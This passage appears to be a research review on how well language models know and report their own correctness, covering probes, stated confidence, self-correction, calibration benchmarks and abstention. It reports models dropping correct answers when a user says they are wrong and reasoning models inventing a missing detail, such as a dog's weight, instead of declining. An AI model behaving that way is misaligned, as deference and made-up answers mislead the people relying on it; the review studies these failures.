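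A similar pattern appears when models predict their behaviour more broadly, such as whether they would give in to a user who disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models' predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behaviour about as well (0.28) as their predictions for themselves did (0.24). By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations written by other models.

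### Questions on which models disagree

The main reply to the sceptics is that these comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose model B can predict perfectly whether it will answer a factual question correctly, but knows nothing about model A. If B uses its predictions about itself as predictions about A, it will be right about A roughly 80% of the time. B's knowledge of itself would look like knowledge of A, and A would seem to have no advantage in predicting its own answers.

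Blandfort and Pawar give another reason to expect self-knowledge to bring a small advantage on ordinary tests. They estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam results across subjects is specific to a model. If a model struggles with the same subjects as the others, information about that model adds little to a prediction based on which subjects are hard for models in general.

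Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. To predict whether a model A was right, they compared a probe that read A's own activations with probes that read another model B's activations on the same question. On the scored questions, B is right exactly when A is wrong, so information in B's activations about B's own correctness misleads a probe that is predicting A's.

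On factual questions, the probe on the model's own activations was better in all nine comparisons, across three models and three sets of questions. It had no advantage on mathematics. When the researchers scored the probes on all questions instead, the advantage mostly disappeared on factual questions too.

Ashuach and colleagues report that, on factual questions, using a model's own activations instead of another model's closes about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For example, if the other model's activations give an AUROC of 0.500 and the model's own give 0.534, the gain of 0.034 closes about 7% of the distance to 1. When the larger Qwen3-32B was also allowed as an outside predictor, the gains for the three original models were between 0.015 and 0.034, and most were statistically significant. The published percentages imply that the probes on the models' own activations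 scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, little better than guessing.

Part of the gain may also come from the outside probe doing worse rather than the model's own probe doing better. If B's activations contain B's knowledge of itself, a probe that learned to rely on that knowledge will make errors about A on exactly these questions. This would still be evidence that models have private information, but the gain would overstate how much of it helps predict A. The finding is therefore good evidence that models of this size have some self-knowledge on factual questions, but not much.

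### Why facts might differ from mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues favour the explanation that models differ in which facts they can recall. Whether a model can name the mayor of a small town depends on which documents it trained on and how often the mayor appeared in them. Two models with the same overall score can know different mayors, and nothing in a question about one mayor shows which model knows the answer. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on features of the problem itself, such as the number of steps, which any competent model can recognise.

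The location of the signal inside the models fits this account. A model's own activations had no advantage in the early layers, which mostly process the wording of the question. On factual questions, an advantage appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, where the model retrieves stored information. On mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

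A private signal may still not track correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four open models answer questions and then judge whether their answers were correct. Lu built probes from the difference in activations between correct answers that the model accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. On cases where judgement and correctness conflicted, the probes usually ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above correct answers that it rejected. Lu selected these cases on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. But it means that a probe can track a model's judgement of its answer and still appear to detect correctness on ordinary questions, where the two mostly agree.

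Some models do act on information about themselves, at least weakly. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, with the aim of maximizing the team's correct answers. After he adjusted for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, and for human difficulty ratings on some questions, a model's choice to answer still correlated with whether it had got the question right in an earlier test. The correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, and was generally stronger in newer models. However, Ackerman did not adjust for whether other models got the question right, so some of the correlation could reflect some questions being hard for models in general.

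### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* describes part of a mechanism that could give a model information about what it knows. Some directions in the model's activations indicate whether it recognises an entity, such as a person or a film. Strengthening or weakening these directions made the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't know.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, and mapped how the features affect one another. One group, labelled "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and pushes the model towards declining. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer.

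When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model replied "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and said it couldn't tell. When they dropped the assistant format and gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin to complete, it guessed pickleball. The researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features while asking the assistant about Batkin, and it named a sport seemingly at random. When they weakened those features for Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty.

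The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

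This circuit partly supports both sides. Which names a model recognises depends on its own training, so the circuit can carry information that another model lacks. But nearly every model recognises famous people, and the circuit responds to how familiar a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the person. The researchers were unsure whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. They also had to change the features greatly to get clear effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

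### When a sense of difficulty is enough

When a model must decide whether to ask a person for help, the source of its estimate often doesn't matter. If nearly every model fails on a certain kind of question, the model should probably ask, even if its estimate uses no information about itself. Estimates of difficulty work best for very easy and very hard questions. Moran and Whiting found a correlation of 0.59 between the difficulty implied by models' replies and the models' performance on general knowledge questions. Without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. Some drop is expected when the easiest and hardest cases are left out, but good estimates matter most for the questions in between, where it is less clear whether to ask.

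An outside predictor can also judge whether a model's answers are correct, sometimes better than the model itself can. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. In predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, it achieved an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama's own P(True). In a system that could decline to answer and had to keep errors to 5% of the answers it gave, Qwen's predictions allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own estimates. The comparison favors Qwen, which had learned from thousands of graded answers, while Llama's check had not.

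In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own results using only its own record. It scored 0.835, while the version trained on the records of all eight models scored 0.867 on the same answers. The second version had about eight times as much training data, but being able to learn from many models' mistakes is a practical advantage of outside predictors. Such a predictor also needs only the text of the question and answer, so it works on models whose developers withhold token probabilities.

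General difficulty is a poor guide where a model is unusually weak. Suppose most models correctly answer 90% of questions about a certain tax form, but one model gets only 50% right. An estimate based on general difficulty would be about 90%, so a system that refers questions to a person when the estimate is below 80% would refer none of them, and half of the model's answers would be wrong. Where the model is unusually strong, the same system would refer questions to people unnecessarily.

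A record of the model's past results can reveal such weaknesses even if the model can't report them. When Xiao and colleagues trained a version of their predictor without information about which model had given each answer, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. The full predictor had evidently learned something about the strengths and weaknesses of particular models. This information matters even more when a system passes doubtful questions to a second model instead of a person. An estimate based on general difficulty is the same for both models, so it can't show which is more likely to be right.

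## Whether a model judges an answer worse because it wrote it

Qwen3-8B judged the correctness of Gemma3-4B's answers far more accurately than Gemma3-4B did. This may be partly because Qwen3-8B knows more, but a model might also be worse at judging an answer because it wrote it. In principle, a model should estimate its correctness at least as well after answering as before, because it then has both the question and the answer. It could lose that advantage if it reads its own answer less critically than one it didn't write.

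### The same answer under two labels

Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used these labels to change who seemed to have given an answer. They gave six open models (4 to 70 billion parameters) questions from the MMLU exam, each with an answer in either the assistant's message or the user's. They then measured the model's confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

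Every model was more confident in the answer when it carried the assistant's label, however confidence was measured. The average gap was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. GPT-5.2's gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points, respectively. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher under the assistant's label, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 in the same order.

The researchers asked about all four options in turn. Only one can be right, so a consistent model's four confidences would add up to 100%. Under the assistant's label, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. It still averaged between 135% and 243% under the user's label, so the label explains only part of the overconfidence.

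Most of these answers were options the model would not have chosen. That may exaggerate the problem, because having given an answer is normally some evidence that the model favours it. But the gap also appeared on questions without options, averaging 10 to 20 points on the GSM8K word problems and 8 to 20 on an open-ended version of MMLU. The percentage prompt also asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the label was not the only difference. The study measured calibration, not discrimination, so it doesn't show whether the label makes models worse at ranking their answers.

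Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar effect with answers the model had given itself. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was a city's, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the prompt added no new information, the model never changed an answer it could see, and its confidence was 21 points too high on average. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

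Across all versions of the test, some of which included advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Simple copying doesn't explain the result, because in a very easy task (picking the even number out of two), the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had planted as its own.

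### Mistakes that models correct only for other people

Higher confidence would matter less if models still corrected their mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, one model explained that the answer is 2. When its own reply contained the same statement, it simply stopped there. Tsui measured the gap by

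$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time in one case and 28% in the other has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot.

Tsui attributes this to the text that developers use in post-training. In most of the ordinary collections he examined, the typical example contained none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models could already correct these errors.

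Models find it much harder to catch errors they make by themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so removing the label is not enough for most real mistakes. Some of those catches may also come from having another turn to reply, which the design can't separate from the change of label.

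### Asking the model to reconsider

Early reports that models could correct their own reasoning were misleading. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model then never revises a right answer, so revision cannot lower its accuracy. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. GPT-4's accuracy without the key fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

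Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to revise their answers without any outside feedback. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on problems about cause and correlation. If a model is right with probability $a$ at first, repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

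$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Revision therefore helps only if $a$ is below $r/(r+h)$. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that revision could make wrong. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the threshold was about 87%. Its initial accuracy was 89%, and revision lowered it by 1.1 points.

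The remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction methods can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but help reasoning models little.

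A correctness estimate could help select which answers to revise. Zhang trained a program to make this choice from features of the first answer, including the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. Selection failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on the problems about cause and correlation, where revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7% but selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

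### Deference or doubt

Disagreeing with a model puts more pressure on it than neutrally asking it to check its answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | Wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | Wrong to right |
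|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half its right answers when the user asked if it was sure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 71% of its right answers when the user said it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro lost far fewer. These 2025 models differ too much to support a general figure for how easily models abandon right answers when challenged.

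To tell whether a model that abandons a right answer deferred to the user or had real doubts, one has to compare how often a challenge changes its right answers and its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then changes half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it abandons, 30 were right, the same 60% as before, so whether it changes an answer gives no information about whether that answer was right. If it instead changes 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, it abandons 6 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Then 80% of the abandoned answers were wrong, which suggests that the challenge brought out useful doubts.

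Saadat and Nemzer did not report how often a wrong answer changed to another wrong one, so we can't make the full comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still seems to have shown more deference than useful doubt. Even if it had changed all 69 of its wrong answers when told "You are wrong!", 57% of the answers it abandoned would have been right.

Kumaran and colleagues could measure how far a model overreacts, because they told it how reliable the disagreement was. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. The model's confidence should fall to

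$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have on average. In this example, that would take it down to about 37%, so it would switch. Advice that agreed with the model had close to the correct effect. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a simple tendency to please would have exaggerated both kinds of advice. The model also changed its mind less often when it had been more confident, so its own estimate still influenced the outcome.

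Models can also abandon correct answers when nobody has told them they are wrong. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it a coherent argument for a wrong option. Seven models running without reasoning abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than single sentences on average. Telling the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the share of answers abandoned by 7.1 points on average. The study covered only initially correct answers, so it can't show whether good arguments would have been equally effective against wrong ones.

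### Estimates before and after answering

If seeing its answers helps a model judge them, its estimates should improve once it has finished. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with people on three tasks: identifying 20 sketches, answering 22 trivia questions, and answering 30 questions about an unnamed university. After a short practice round, participants estimated how many answers they would get right, and they estimated again at the end without having seen their results. The table gives the average error in these estimates before and after the task.

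| | Sketches (20) | Trivia (22) | University (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95, then 2.36 | 3.51, then 3.72 | 4.84, then 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47, then 3.67 | 3.39, then 3.42 | 6.39, then 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10, then 13.47 | 4.94, then 6.65 | 1.57, then 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 2.15, then 1.44 | 1.08, then 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 2.50, then 2.07 | 3.98, then 3.64 |

Gemini's estimates got worse every time. It predicted that it would identify 10 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. ChatGPT's estimates got clearly worse on the sketches and barely changed on the other tasks. Claude Haiku's estimates improved on both of its tasks.

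Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) also got better calibration from advance estimates in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They gave three models science questions in groups of ten. The models either answered all ten and estimated how many they had got right, or only estimated how many they could get right and answered in a separate prompt. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, the advance estimates had a lower expected calibration error (ECE): 0.132 instead of 0.179 for GPT-4o, 0.145 instead of 0.247 for Llama 3 70B, and 0.138 instead of 0.387 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

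Most of the improvement came on hard questions. On college biology, where the models were right about 90% of the time, ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.17 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.17 for Claude. The advance estimates were generally lower, which reduces calibration error when a model is overconfident but increases it when the model is nearly always right.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and asked them for totals, so they don't show whether a model can better identify its individual mistakes after answering. The success of the Gnosis predictor suggests that the answer contains useful information, but these models seem to lack a reliable way to turn that information into a stated number.

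### Which remedy fits which cause

The simplest explanation for missed errors is that a model uses the same knowledge to answer a question and to check the answer, so a false belief that leads to a wrong answer will also make that answer look right. This explanation requires no bias towards the model's own work, and it would explain why Tsui's models missed most of their real errors under either label. Starting a new conversation with only the question and the answer would not correct the belief, but using a different model might help if it doesn't share the mistake. Copies of the same model are a poor substitute. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain vote over the same number of answers reached 88.2%.

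Training may explain why the label alone changes a model's confidence, which shared beliefs can't. Assistants are trained mainly on polished replies, which rarely show an assistant correcting itself. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. If this is the cause, a fresh context should help, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends, and so should presenting the answer as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting it as the user's, which requires no training. This could make the model defer to the user, but in their tests it lowered confidence overall.

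Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned most of its right answers when a user contradicted it, so training does not simply make assistants defend whatever they have said. Kumaran and colleagues propose that a model gains confidence when it can see its earlier answer and, separately, loses too much confidence when it is contradicted.

A fluent explanation may also persuade a model regardless of who wrote it. The results of Nikeghbal and colleagues support this, although the small effect of length suggests that an explanation's plausibility matters more than its length. A fresh context would then help only if it showed the answer without the explanation. Asking the model to look for faults could also help by making it consider reasons against the answer, but it may then find faults in right answers too. When Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, all five lowered average accuracy. The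 neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

Hiding who wrote the answer is an easy first step toward a better-calibrated confidence score. It helps much less with finding errors, since Tsui's models caught at most about one in nine of their real mistakes that way. Catching more would take a checker with different knowledge, or outside evidence such as a document or a test result.

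## How estimates hold up across subjects, question formats and newer models

Suppose a company has a person check every answer with confidence below 80%. The rule works only if 80% confidence corresponds to roughly the same accuracy next month, on other subjects and perhaps with a newer model. The P(IK) experiments gave an early reason to doubt this, because the ranking of answers carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. Estimates can also shift when only the form of the question changes.

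### Changing the options or the scale

Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were less well calibrated when they had to write out an option, and even less so when "none of the above" replaced the last option. On the MMLU exam, that replacement also reduced accuracy markedly. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it five or twenty worked examples did not fix this.

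A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the options, but "none of the above" requires it to judge each option by itself. If the three other options have a 30%, 10% and 10% chance of being right, "none of the above" should get 50%. A model that only compares the three will give the first one 60%, because 30 is 60% of their total. Replacing an option with "none of the above" may have made some questions ambiguous, but Kadavath and colleagues thought the change made sense for the vast majority of the exam.

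Stated confidence depends on the scale as well. Dai and Wang, who found that models mostly repeat a few round numbers, also compared five scales, from 0–5 up to 0–100. They measured discrimination with a score from psychology called meta-d′. Let $H$ be the share of right answers with confidence above some cut-off and $F$ the share of wrong answers above it. Then

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

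where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, the score is about 1. If the two shares are equal, it is 0.

All seven models scored best on the 0–20 scale and worst on the 0–5 scale. Scores on the 0–20 scale were only slightly higher than on the 0–100 scale, at 1.92 versus 1.84 for GPT-5.2 and 1.52 versus 1.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cut-offs may explain part of the pattern, since they were set at 90% and 95% of the scale, and on the 0–5 scale only a 5 is above either of them.

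A badly chosen scale hurt the estimates more than a well-chosen one helped them. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's score fell to 1.38 because the models still gave mostly numbers near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's numbers were clearly outside the range. The models seem to choose these numbers partly out of habit and only partly by judging the answer.

Small models' confidence ratings can bunch so closely near the top of the scale that they barely help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven open models 524 trivia questions and requested a confidence rating from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never went below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. A cut-off can't help much here because no threshold can separate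 right from wrong among answers that share the same top rating.

Cacioli then tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five models that had previously answered most questions correctly got fewer than 5% right. The prompt told them to classify their confidence without any explanation, so they may have skipped the answer. Rewording the percentage question doesn't seem to fix overconfidence either. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in its tests, and that every model remained overconfident when the question was rephrased.

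A model may contain information about whether its answer is correct even when its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes on small models reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. Larger models' stated confidence also reflects more of this information. The six main models in Dai and Wang's study had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 on the ordinary 0–100 scale, even though they tended to give round numbers.

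### One number for a long answer

A single percentage is harder to interpret when the answer contains many claims. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. On average, 95% of the claims will be right. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is free of errors is only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

That figure changes if the errors are related. If the model sometimes confuses two people and then gets every claim wrong, the chance of a flawless biography could be as high as 95%. If every biography contains exactly one error, the chance is zero. So the chance that each claim is correct doesn't determine the chance that the whole biography is correct.

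If a model is asked how likely the biography is to be right, the calibrated answer could be 95% if the marker grades the share of correct claims, or 36% if every claim must be correct. For most purposes, a separate estimate for each claim, as in SelfCheckGPT, is more useful because it also shows the reader which claims to check.

A single invalid step is enough to invalidate a proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on proofs in simple notation that a program can check. The models often wrote faulty steps that they recognised as faulty when shown them in isolation. Asking a model about one step at a time can therefore uncover errors that it missed while writing the whole proof.

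### Mathematics, facts, medicine and code

Estimates work better for some kinds of mathematics than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes calculations such as taking the third decimal digit of √867, multiplying it by √456 and rounding. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on these. However, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found widespread miscalibration, mostly overconfidence, when models had to fill in gaps in chains of equations. They concluded that simply accepting answers above some confidence level would be unreliable.

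One likely reason models are overconfident about their proofs is that success on problems that ask only for a final answer is a poor guide to success on proofs. The reasoning model o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition that asks only for final answers, but 6% on one of the proof-writing tasks. If its confidence reflected its record on final answers, it would be far too high for proofs. The proof study measured calibration, so the models might still have been more confident in their better attempts than in their worse ones.

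On factual recall, calibration usually fails first. Discrimination depends heavily on the estimation method. The small models' stated confidence was barely useful on trivia, while P(True) ranked answers fairly well in models of broadly similar size. A model also has less to check when it recalls facts. It can redo a calculation, but it can't work out the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*, which is one of the questions in ConfidenceBench.

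In medicine, a model can be fairly good at ranking its exam answers by how likely they are to be correct, yet still fail to hold back when it lacks essential information about a patient. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.751 for a Gemini model's stated confidence on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Exam questions normally contain everything needed to answer them, but patient descriptions in MediQ, a set included in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), may lack essential details. Models almost never declined to answer when they should have. The trained models in the study by Yax and colleagues were highly confident in medical answers that they reliably got wrong, so calibration and discrimination can both fail in this subject.

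Confidence can also be less stable on harder material. In the study that used MedQA, a Claude model rated its confidence several times for the same question. Its ratings varied about six times as much on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam.

For code, the P(IK) results suggest that discrimination is modest when the predictor hasn't been trained on coding problems and good when it has, and that this training also improves calibration. Tests of software knowledge measure something else, such as whether a model remembers which version of a library introduced a feature. Good estimates on those tests don't show that the model can tell whether its own program works. Running the program is usually a better check than either kind of estimate.

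### Newer models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. Models state their confidence in each answer. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the models available at the test's launch in early 2025 had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. In late November 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%.

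The error is a relative of ECE that counts large gaps more heavily:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Like ECE, it can fall just because a model gets more answers right. The table therefore includes, for comparison, the error of a model that always wrote "100%", which is about 100 minus its accuracy. The figures for the named models come from a February 2026 table in an encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

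| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second entry, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Compared with constant certainty, much of the progress is in accuracy. The top entry's error of 39 is less than half of Llama 4 Maverick's, but it is still close to what the entry would get if it always claimed to be certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is even closer. The second entry is the exception, with a far lower error than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at almost the same accuracy. Better calibration on this test is clearly possible, but it doesn't come automatically with higher accuracy.

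The errors above 80% at launch also overstate how badly calibrated those models were in general, because the exam included only questions that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly. A model that gives 90% confidence to 1,000 questions and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated on them, but a test made up of the 100 it missed would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect should be weaker for later models, which were not used to select the questions, though they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

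Errors in the answer key make models look more overconfident than they are, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. The Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale AI, released a cleaned-up version in September 2026.

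### Fifteen models on 200 new questions

ConfidenceBench avoids some of these problems. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are private, newly written and not chosen for being beyond current models. They are split equally among four subjects: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, words from well-known texts, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models three times each and used the Brier score to grade their stated confidence.

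They compared the results with 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence each time, and five models did worse. This comparison is too harsh on models with middling accuracy. A fairer baseline for a model with accuracy $a$ is $a(1-a)$, the score it would get by reporting $a$ as its confidence in every answer. The table includes this baseline for some of the models.

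| | Accuracy | Brier score | Baseline $a(1-a)$ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
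| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie on the Brier score because Claude's more informative estimates offset Gemini's higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were no better than giving the same probability for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse than that, although it is a newer model, so newer models don't always give better estimates.

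ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that within each generation, the larger model had the lower Brier score. This is partly the effect of accuracy again. The score of Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.042 better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their baselines already differ by 0.032.

The good scores may come largely from models telling the four kinds of question apart, which they can do even if they can't tell which of their calculations went wrong. A question about a kiosk in Madrid is easy to recognise as a guess, and a calculation is easy to recognise as doable. The questions meant to be unknowable could also be partly guessed. The better models stated about 25% confidence on them but were right far more often, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. The human result comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

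### Whether longer reasoning helps

GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at the low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. The improvement from low to standard looks real, though scores varied by up to 0.016 between runs. The high setting brought no further improvement.

Reasoning seems to hurt models' performance when the right response is not to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a user who says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, which can't be answered without the dog's weight. AbstentionBench contains over 35,000 questions that lack a definite answer for reasons such as missing details, false premises or events too recent for the model to know about. It mixes them with answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always declining.

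Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and mainly measured how often they abstained when they should have. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then made up a value for the missing detail in the final answer. More reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained almost equally often. A small model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human markers 88% of the time, which is good enough to detect differences as large as 24% but not small ones.

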